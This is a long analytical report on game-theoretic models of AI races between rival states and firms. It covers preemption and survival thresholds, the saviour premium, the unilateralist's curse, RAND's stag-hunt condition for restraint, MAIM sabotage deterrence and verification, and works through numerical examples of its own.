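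Some evidence suggests that people copy a reckless rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The most reliable predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice.

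In the experiment, however, each player endangered only itself, so caution protected the person who chose it. Participants tended to match their rivals although Polborn's reason for matching didn't apply. This suggests that people may follow a reckless rival even when it isn't in their interest, but it doesn't test the model.

### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a related result about when to deploy an AI. The first of two states to deploy is the leader, and it pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AI stays under control and is worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The payoffs are

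Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The payoffs from leading and following both include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better if V is above the preemption threshold, I / ((1 − 2S)π). When the winner takes everything, S is zero and the threshold is I/π.

Leading can be better than following and still have a negative expected value. Its expected value is positive only if V is above a second threshold, the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". For example, suppose the investment costs 1, a catastrophe does 100 in damage, the chance of control is 80% and the AI is worth 10 to a winner who takes everything. Leading is then worth −13 and following −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, which would give each of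 them 0, but each expects the other to deploy.

With the investment cost still at 1 and the winner still taking everything, the thresholds change like this:

| Chance of control | Cost of catastrophe | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 80% | 200 | 1.25 | 51.25 |
| 40% | 100 | 2.5 | 152.5 |

Doubling the cost of catastrophe widens the suicide region but doesn't move the preemption threshold. (The width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, though Tan's Proposition 3 reverses the subtraction.) Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. There, the cost of war doesn't cancel, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

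The preemption threshold depends on the probability of catastrophe. When the chance of control halves from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles, so a state that is more pessimistic about control waits until the AI is worth more. Tan goes too far in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, by arguing that "even if the probability of catastrophe is high, states will still race". In the model, they race only if the prize is large enough. That condition may be easy to meet. If AI is worth fifty times what it costs to build, a state prefers leading to following whenever it believes the chance of control is above 2%.

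In Tan's model, the states share one estimate of the chance of control. If A put it at 10% and B at 90%, A's threshold would be ten times the investment cost and B's about 1.1 times (this report's own working). If each state deploys as soon as leading beats following, B deploys long before A wants to, and A's estimate has no effect on the date. But B can wait without losing the lead, because it knows that A does not want to go first until the AI is worth much more. B can use that time for further safety work if it sees any benefit in it.

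Disagreement about the size of the catastrophe does not affect either state's choice between leading and following. Tan leaves unequal catastrophe costs to future work, but each state compares its own payoffs from the two options, so its own cost, D, cancels out regardless of its rival's.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar situation among firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Below a critical market size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but firms still race above that size, where achieving it has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

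Polborn's two models give opposite results on the effect of extra competitors. In the 2026 model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous. In the 2025 model, more players make the best equilibrium safer. The claim that two rivals are the worst case therefore has much weaker support than the claim that competition makes careful players take risks they dislike.

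### The unilateralist's curse

So far the players have raced because they want to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the least worried party can set the outcome even when everyone wants only what is best for all. Several people can each launch a project that affects everybody. Each estimates its value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody launches it is

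1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one does is 29% with two people and about 50% with four. The risk grows even if nobody is biased, because the most optimistic person decides and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high.

In an AI race, this gives B a reason to doubt its own estimate. If both sides' estimates of the risk contain honest errors, the lower one is more likely to be an underestimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should require a higher estimated value before acting. In one of their examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but each of two people should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above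 1.

Rival governments aren't trying to serve the common good, so correcting for honest errors wouldn't remove B's wish to win. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that society often limits the curse, through international negotiation or the long series of tests required for new drugs. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups.

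### How much danger a second racer adds

In Polborn's and Tan's models, a side that joins its rival in racing adds no danger. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose A estimates its rival risk and its joint risk at 30% each. If B races, A expects −37 from pausing and −30 from racing, so A races too. If A estimates both risks at 90%, it expects −91 from pausing and −90 from racing, so it still races.

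But as A's rival risk rises from 30% to 90%, the added risk needed to keep A out falls from 7 percentage points to 1. So when A is most afraid, even a small added risk can overturn the view that fear makes no difference.

A second racer could easily add that much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a catastrophe at any of three labs ruins all of them, and each lab creates a third of the total hazard. If all three go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one stopped and the others carried on as before, it would be about 60% (this report's calculation), so the third lab adds 15 points. Gan's labs race anyway, but they would lose only their commercial stake in a catastrophe. A state that considered catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good would stay out.

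It may also matter who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's progress creates danger, so a firm that is behind adds none by racing until it catches up. If the hazard is high enough, the leader gains by holding at the safe level for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. So A's fear can keep the danger down until B catches up, but only if A is ahead.

### When restraint slows the other side

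How much risk B takes also depends on how hard A competes. In Polborn's model the players choose at the same time, so A can't influence B by holding back. This report calculated what would happen if A could commit first, using the example where A thinks looseness is four times as dangerous as B does. If A commits to half the looseness it would otherwise have chosen, B needs less looseness to stay ahead, and B's estimate of the risk falls from 6.7% to 4.9%. A's estimate falls from 26.7% to 19.5%. If A commits to a tenth of its original looseness, its estimate falls to about 6.5%. In both cases A is less likely to win but is better off by its own estimate.

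According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's work with Polborn also suggests that a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may gain. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of three labs adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound every lab.

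A's promise of restraint can slow B only if A is unable to go back on it. Once B has settled on its own level, A does best to loosen until it matches B, and B won't slow down if it expects this.

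## The view that the more fearful side races or threatens harder

In the views covered so far, A's fear either makes it yield or makes little difference to what it does. On a third view, fear makes A race or threaten to attack B's project. A might race because it thinks its own AI would be safer than B's and wants to finish first. Or it might think nobody's AI is safe and try to stop B by force.

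### The saviour premium

David Tan derives the first motive in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using the same leader and follower as before. The cost of catastrophe cancelled out there because a state expected the same risk whoever deployed. Now suppose a state gives its own AI a probability π_self of staying under control and its rival's AI a lower probability, π_rival. Its own risk is then 1 − π_self and its rival risk is 1 − π_rival. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

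Leader: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π_rival)D

Here V is the value of the AI, D the cost of catastrophe and I the investment. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium. It is the expected damage a state thinks it prevents by deploying before its rival does. With the premium included, leading is better than following once V is above

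(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose the investment costs 10, π_self is 0.8 and π_rival is 0.7. Without the premium, the threshold is 12.5. If a catastrophe costs 50, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 6.25. If a catastrophe costs 100, the premium covers the whole investment and the threshold is 0. If a catastrophe costs more than 100, the state would deploy an AI with no economic value just to keep its rival from deploying one.

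Tan concludes that the actors most worried about existential risk and about their rivals' weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. That is true of a state that comes to think catastrophe would be worse. If it comes to think catastrophe is more likely, the effect depends on whose AI it is worried about. With D at 50 and I at 10 (this report's own working):

| Own risk | Rival risk | Threshold for deploying first |
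|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 6.25 |
| 60% | 70% | 12.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 |

A state whose two risk estimates rise from 20% and 30% to 60% and 70% has become much more pessimistic, but it now waits until AI is worth twice as much before deploying. If the estimates rise to 40% and 60% instead, the gap between them doubles and the state would deploy immediately.

Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but this seems wrong. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a harmful project goes ahead because the least worried person has misjudged it. Under the saviour premium, the worried party goes ahead, and it may have judged both AIs correctly.

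### Joining a race to make it safer

Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. In a race, neither side knows who will win, so A has to average over both possibilities (again this report's own working). Write a for A's own risk and b for its rival risk. Suppose each side is equally likely to win and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. With the usual payoffs of 10, −10 and −100, A expects this against a racing B:

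A races: ½ × [10(1 − a) − 100a] + ½ × [−10(1 − b) − 100b]

A pauses: −10(1 − b) − 100b

The gain from racing is therefore 10 + 45b − 55a.

If A's own risk is 10% and its rival risk is 40%, it expects −23.5 from racing and −46 from pausing, a gain of 22.5 from racing. If both risks are half as large, it expects −11.75 and −28, a gain of 16.25. The more frightened A therefore expects to gain more by racing. Both versions of A would race if doing so used no resources, but if it used up money and political capital worth 20, only the more frightened one would race.

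Yet the more frightened A is in a stag hunt and would pause if B did, because racing alone is worth −1 to it. When the risks are halved, racing alone is worth 4.5, so the calmer A is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does.

However, if the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, the frightened A should pause only if it is at least 96% sure that B will. The threshold found earlier was 90% for a side that puts the catastrophe risk of each AI at 10%, and it would be only 15% if A put both risks at 40%. So when A fears AI in general, it needs little assurance that B will pause, but when it fears B's AI in particular, it needs to be nearly certain.

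A's safety reason for joining can also disappear during the race. If haste raises the risk from A's AI from 10% to 40%, that AI is no safer than B's, and A's entry no longer reduces the chance of catastrophe. A still does better by 6 if it races than if it stays out, because it might win. Staying out would be better only if the risk from A's AI passed 51%. A's entry may also make B hurry. If the race raises the risk to 40% for A's AI and 60% for B's, A expects −49 from racing, compared with −46 if it had let B race alone.

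### The argument in the AI industry

AI companies have made this argument publicly. Anthropic called its work "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. Tan writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the firm needs to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Tan gives Elon Musk as another example, because he presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google and promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

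Other statements sound similar but rest on different reasoning. Tan includes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, for presenting American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. Their claim is about how bad losing would be. It would hold even if a Chinese AI were as likely to stay under control as an American one, and the saviour premium were therefore zero.

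In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have blocked a release and instead adopted goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company pausing while the others sprint doesn't make the world safer. This argument requires only that Anthropic add little danger by joining the race, not that its AI be safer than its competitors'.

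None of this proves that fear drives these companies, because a company that only wanted to win would have good reason to say the same things. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, which offered a chance to catch up. They can't have been trying to save anyone, since each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player.

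### Two would-be saviours, and a rival who might have waited

Both sides can be would-be saviours, as in the earlier example where each thought its own AI safer than its rival's. This is likely because each side knows its own precautions in detail but sees little of its rival's, so it can easily think its rival careless when it just doesn't know what precautions the rival takes.

A saviour may also be racing against a rival that would have waited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they find that assumption implausible and point out that a state can influence what its opponent does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a later paper they wrote with Matthew Rendall, argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

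A had to be 96% sure that B would wait because the two were assumed to choose independently, so A's racing didn't change what B did. To account for this objection, suppose instead that B watches A and joins any race that A starts. Racing then gives A −23.5 for certain, while pausing gives it 0 if B waits too and −46 if B races. A now does better to pause if it thinks B is at least 49% likely to wait.

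But B won't wait if it is fearless enough. If it puts its own risk at 5%, it expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing alone and 0 from a mutual pause. The objection is strongest when B hasn't started racing for a reason other than caution, such as not believing superintelligence is close.

### Sabotage as a response to fear

If A thinks every AI is equally dangerous, it has no saviour premium, but it can still try to stop B's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

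MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it threatens a first strike, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares it to Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. If the threat works, states restrain themselves and no attacks take place.

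Hendrycks and colleagues give two grounds for sabotage. The rival might lose control of its AI and ruin everyone, or it might keep control and dominate everyone else. The payoffs used here cover both. Suppose a strike lowers A's payoff by 30 and forces B back into a mutual pause (this report's own working). That is a very large loss, as bad for A as a 30% chance of a war that does as much harm as an AI catastrophe.

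If A puts all three risks at 40%, letting B race unopposed means an expected loss of 46, of which 40 comes from catastrophe and 6 from defeat. Racing against B means an expected loss of 40. The strike is the least bad option, so the threat to carry it out is credible. If A puts all three risks at 1%, its expected loss from letting B race falls to 10.9. The strike would then bring a loss nearly three times as large as the one it prevents, so the threat is not credible.

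In brinkmanship, fear made A's threats less credible, because carrying them out would raise the very risk A feared. Sabotage is meant to lower that risk, so fear gives A more reason to act, as it does the Soviet leaders in Ellsberg's analysis.

The saviour motive makes this threat less credible. Suppose A still puts the risk from its rival's AI at 40% but the risk from its own at 10%. It could then race and expect −23.5, which is better than the −30 it would expect from a strike. The safer A thinks its own AI is, the less reason B has to expect an attack. A state too far behind can't race instead of striking, which may be why Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI.

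A state can also have a credible threat without fearing a loss of control. If it put the harm from losing the race at 50 instead of 10, its expected loss from letting B race would be 50.5 even at a 1% risk of catastrophe. The view that fear gives a state leverage therefore holds whether the state fears losing the race or losing control, and an observer can't tell from a credible threat which fear is behind it.

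### What the less fearful side has to believe

A's fear deters B only if B knows about it. Suppose B puts every risk at 1% and assumes that A does too. B works out that a strike would cost A 30 to avoid a loss of 10.9, concludes that A is bluffing, and races. If A in fact puts the risk at 40%, it strikes. Each side has acted sensibly on its own beliefs, and they end up in a conflict that neither wanted. (How A could prove its fear is a separate problem, since a fearless A would also like to seem afraid.)

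B doesn't need to be certain of an attack to back down. It expects 8.9 from racing unopposed and 0 from pausing. If being attacked leaves B worse off than pausing by an amount c, B does better to pause when the chance of an attack is above

8.9 / (8.9 + c)

With c at 20, the required chance is 31%. It rises towards 100% as c shrinks, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND suspect that c is small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting an AI programme would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If B loses its programme either way, it may as well try to build the AI and hope that no attack comes.

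Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still be useful if B races anyway. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, especially handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, would push B towards safer ones. B would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. This is a reasonable case for threatening sabotage, but it doesn't show that MAIM stops the race.

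A could raise c by threatening to hit more than the AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, argues that MAIM would probably need such threats because sabotage alone is likely to delay a project rather than stop it. But broader attacks are far more likely to start a war, so they may also cost A more than 30, which would make the threat less credible.

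### Whether sabotage would work

Suppose a state can't race and an attack would itself lower its payoff by 30. If the state puts its rival risk at 40%, sabotage is worthwhile only if it is at least 65% likely to succeed. If it puts that risk at 90%, a 33% chance of success is enough. Greater fear therefore makes a state willing to try less reliable attacks, which makes its threat more credible but not more effective.

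There is little evidence on how well sabotage works. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably disabled only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. It adds that in tabletop exercises, sabotage has repeatedly slowed both countries' AI projects without halting either. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, because data centres are large and hard to hide, AI companies' security is lax and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

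An attack might also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than attack, and the Americans might mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff. In a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then sabotages American AI effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI by at least six months. The multiplication treats the steps as largely independent, but Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

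A also has to be able to tell whether B is racing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of a country whose stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud computing project looks like a rush towards superintelligence. If A attacks on this kind of suspicion, B may be hit about as often when it pauses as when it races. Pausing then makes B no safer, so the threat gives it no reason to pause. Worse, each side may expect the other to attack out of fear and decide to attack first.

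MAIM settles into a Nash equilibrium if B knows how frightened A is and A can see what B is doing. B pauses, A leaves it alone, and neither gains by changing course. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, objects that MAIM never settles into one, which is too strong in this case. But if A can't see B's choice, no pair of definite choices is stable. A has no reason to attack if B pauses, but B races once it expects to be left alone. A then wants to attack, and B would rather pause if it expects that.

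Some researchers at RAND want to rely less on such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If A became so resilient that losing the race did it no harm, it would have less reason to attack B when it expected B to keep control of its AI. But if A put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, its expected loss if B raced would fall only from 46 to 40, so striking and losing 30 would still look better to A.

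## The view that both sides can hold back without agreeing about the danger

On a fourth view, both sides can hold back because each is afraid enough of AI itself, rather than of sabotage by its rival, even if one is far more afraid than the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Neither state can choose mutual restraint by itself, so the claim must mean that each would hold back if it expected the other to. The two governments don't have to agree on the probability of catastrophe, as long as each puts it above its own threshold.

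Whether both sides can hold back depends less on how much they disagree than on whether the lower risk estimate is above a threshold. With the payoffs used here, a side prefers a mutual pause to racing alone if it puts its own risk above 9.1%. Suppose A puts all three risks at 40% and B puts them all at 12% (this report's own working). Both are in a stag hunt, and a mutual pause is an equilibrium even though A's estimate is more than three times B's. If A's estimate were 10% and B's 8%, they would almost agree, but B would race whatever A did.

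Disagreement still makes a pause harder to reach. Under the stag hunt formula given earlier, A pauses if it thinks B is at least 15% likely to pause, but B pauses only if it thinks A is at least 73% likely to. B needs much more reassurance because it thinks a race is less dangerous.

### RAND's condition for restraint

In Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND, exactly one of two countries develops AGI. Coming first is worth F and coming second is worth S. (The RAND paper calls these payoffs A and B, which here are the names of the two sides.) Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected catastrophe cost, c. Each country's expected payoffs are:

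| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5F + 0.5S | xF + (1 − x)S − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − x)F + xS − c | 0.5F + 0.5S − c |

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

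Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could cooperate if both came to believe that the risks outweigh the first-mover advantage. The two countries would also need ways to verify each other's commitments and to make the danger common knowledge, meaning that each knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. In the model, both countries have the same c.

The model can easily give each country its own estimate of the loss from catastrophe, c (again this report's own working). Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 25%. The gain from accelerating is then 20. If A puts the loss at 60 and B puts it at 25, both estimates are above 20, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The countries can disagree about the loss as long as each knows that the other's estimate is above 20 and expects the other to act on it.

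If B puts the cost at 15, it accelerates whatever A does. Before subtracting its own cost of 60, A then expects −20 from the baseline pace and 0 from accelerating. A incurs that cost in either case, so it accelerates too. If one country's estimate of the cost is low enough, both accelerate, however high the other's estimate is.

B loses from this by its own estimate, because it expects 45 from mutual acceleration and 60 from mutual restraint. It would therefore gain from an agreement that neither country could break, although it would break one that nobody enforced. (A might also pay B to hold back, which depends on what each side knows about the other.)

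Even two countries that are both worried enough may end up accelerating. In this model, a country holds back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above

gain from accelerating / c

With a cost of 60, A needs to be at least 33% sure that B will hold back before it does the same. B, with a cost of 25, needs to be 80% sure of A. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is secretly unworried, it is at most 75% sure, so it accelerates, although it would rather that both held back. If A knows that B has this doubt, A accelerates as well. This is a good reason to want common knowledge of each country's willingness to hold back, which requires less than full agreement about the danger.

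### Restraint over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose a pace in each of many rounds. AGI arrives with a fixed probability in every round, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. They can agree to stay at the baseline pace and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement, so a country that cheats has a head start for only one round.

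If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, the RAND condition for keeping the agreement simplifies to this:

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (gain from accelerating)

When the countries estimate c differently, the condition has to hold for each of them separately (this report's own working). B, which puts c at 15, would accelerate in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, B keeps the agreement as long as AGI is less than 75% likely to arrive in any one round. If B put c at only 2, that probability would have to be below 10%. A's threat to respond is credible because, once B has accelerated for good, A does better by accelerating too.

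So B can be much less worried than the one-shot game suggests and still hold back. Cheating gives it a head start that will probably end before AGI arrives, followed by a race that it expects to leave it worse off. But a round here is the time A needs to notice cheating and respond. If A is slow to notice, or AGI is close, B again has to be nearly as worried as in the one-shot game to hold back.

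### Tan's reply

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan replies that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate. Tan's model starts with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as the default, which is why the size of the catastrophe cancels out in that model.

The two models are more alike than this suggests. In the RAND model, too, the catastrophe cost stops affecting a state's choice once its rival accelerates. In Tan's model, the cost does affect the choice if a state expects its rival not to deploy (this report's own working). The state then compares deployment with the payoff of 0 that it gets if neither deploys, and it should deploy only if the AI's value is above the survival threshold. In the "suicide region", where the value lies between the preemption and survival thresholds,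 the game is a stag hunt, because each state prefers to wait if the other waits and to deploy if the other is about to. A race that has already begun makes it harder for either side to believe that the other will stop, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both do.

If the states disagree about the chance of control, the more optimistic one determines how long they can both wait. In the earlier example, the survival threshold was 152.5 for a state that put the chance of control at 40% and 26.25 for one that put it at 80%. If A holds the first belief and B the second, both can wait while the AI is worth less than 26.25. Above that, B wants to deploy even if A never does. A would still rather wait, but if it can see that B is about to deploy, it will try to deploy first.

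Tan thinks verification can slow a race during development but becomes unstable near the end, when one side may be able to break out. The repeated RAND game supports this view, because the closer AGI is, the more likely it is to arrive before the other side can respond to cheating.

### Moderate fear and great fear

In the RAND model, A never holds back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model it sometimes does, because a state that pauses gives up speed for safety but can still win. Catastrophe happens with probability 1 − s if a racing state wins, and never if a pausing state wins. Here s is the racing state's safety level, which they set at 0.85. C is the cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Racing gives a state a speed advantage of k = (1 − s)/σ over a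 pausing rival. If the winner takes everything, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (1 − P)(1 − e^(−k)) / (1 − s) − 1

and should pause against a racing rival when

C ≥ s(1 − P)(e^k − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

For evenly matched states and a σ of 0.2, these thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16, down from the 1.6 and 8.9 given earlier for a σ of 0.1. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because speed then matters less. A state that pauses while its rival races has a 32% chance of winning when σ is 0.2 and an 18% chance when it is 0.1.

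If two evenly matched states both put the cost below 0.76, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". If both put it between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in "Trust", the stag hunt mentioned earlier. If both put it above 2.16, they are in "Safe Harmony", where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth outcome, "Subversion", can't occur here because it requires one state to be ahead.

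Their model uses the same C for both states. This report's own working gives each side its own C, with σ still at 0.2:

| A's cost | B's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.5 | A pauses and B races |
| 1.5 | 1 | Both pause or both race |
| 3 | 1 | Both pause |

If B puts the cost at 0.5, it races whatever A does. A joins the race if it is moderately fearful and puts the cost at 1.5, but yields if it is very fearful and puts the cost at 3. The model thus combines two of the earlier views, since A follows B's pace until its fear is great enough to make it yield.

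The last row of the table is the best case for restraint without agreement. A puts the cost three times as high as B does, and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. A is so afraid that it will pause whatever B does, so B can pause without fear of losing the race, and B is just worried enough not to exploit A's restraint. If both put the cost at 1.5, they would agree and their average fear would be slightly lower, but they could still end up racing. When A is very afraid, the result is a mutual pause if B puts the cost above 0.76 and an easy win for B otherwise.

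A yields in this model because its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%. The risk falls because A may still win with a safe AI. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would not reduce the danger, and even a very fearful A would race against a racing B. It is doubtful that a state that had really stopped could win a third of the time, so the lower threshold, 0.76, is more plausible than the higher one.

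Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. But the opinion polls they cite are largely of Americans, and a rise on one side does not produce a mutual pause. If A's perceived cost rises from 1.5 to 3 and B's stays at 0.5, only A pauses.

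*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, though ikaxas isn't sure what to make of Xi's remark. An executive's estimate is also weak evidence of a government's, so it is unclear whether the less fearful government's estimate is above its threshold.

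### Slowing to the pace of safety research

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back without stopping. A racing firm's capability grows at speed 1, while safety advances at a slower speed, v. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes while the leading firm is ahead of safety. If that rate is constant, the two cutoffs are

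(1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α

A firm that races gains 1 − v more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − v)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety, so below the first cutoff they do better racing. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − v)α. A firm in front would accept that loss and slow down for a while only above the second cutoff.

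With α at 2, β at 1 and v at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard is no higher than the second cutoff, the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. Their proof allows the firms' profits to differ but assumes they agree about the hazard. Since each firm makes its own comparison, the result also holds when they disagree (again this report's own working). If A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.6, both can keep pacing indefinitely.

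If B puts the hazard at 0.3, it won't keep to a permanent pace, because it expects to do better by racing whatever A does. A can then delay the danger only if it is ahead, and only until B catches up. If the firms start level, A gains nothing by slowing down, however high it thinks the hazard is.

A could change B's decision without changing B's mind about the danger. If safety research sped up and v rose to 0.8, the first cutoff would fall to 0.2. If B put the hazard at 0.3, it would then prefer pacing together, because it would give up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety research. In the model nobody controls v, but a real government that fears AI can pay for safety research and share the results.

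How much hidden capabilities hinder pacing depends on how long they stay hidden. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag of length L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − v)L, which it keeps if both race from then on. If the hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing is impossible however open the firms are. Between the two cutoffs, pacing works only if the lag is short enough. Above the second cutoff, the lag doesn't matter.

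The longest detection lag at which a firm will hold back depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. With the same numbers and the discount rate of 3 from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 keeps to the pace if the lag is under 0.61 units of time. A firm that puts it at 0.6 does so only if the lag is under 0.09 (this report's calculation from their formula). So the less fearful firm holds back only if its rival would detect cheating about seven times as fast. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would shorten the lag by revealing progress before a model's release.

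### What verification has to achieve

Verification is usually a way to reassure each side about the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

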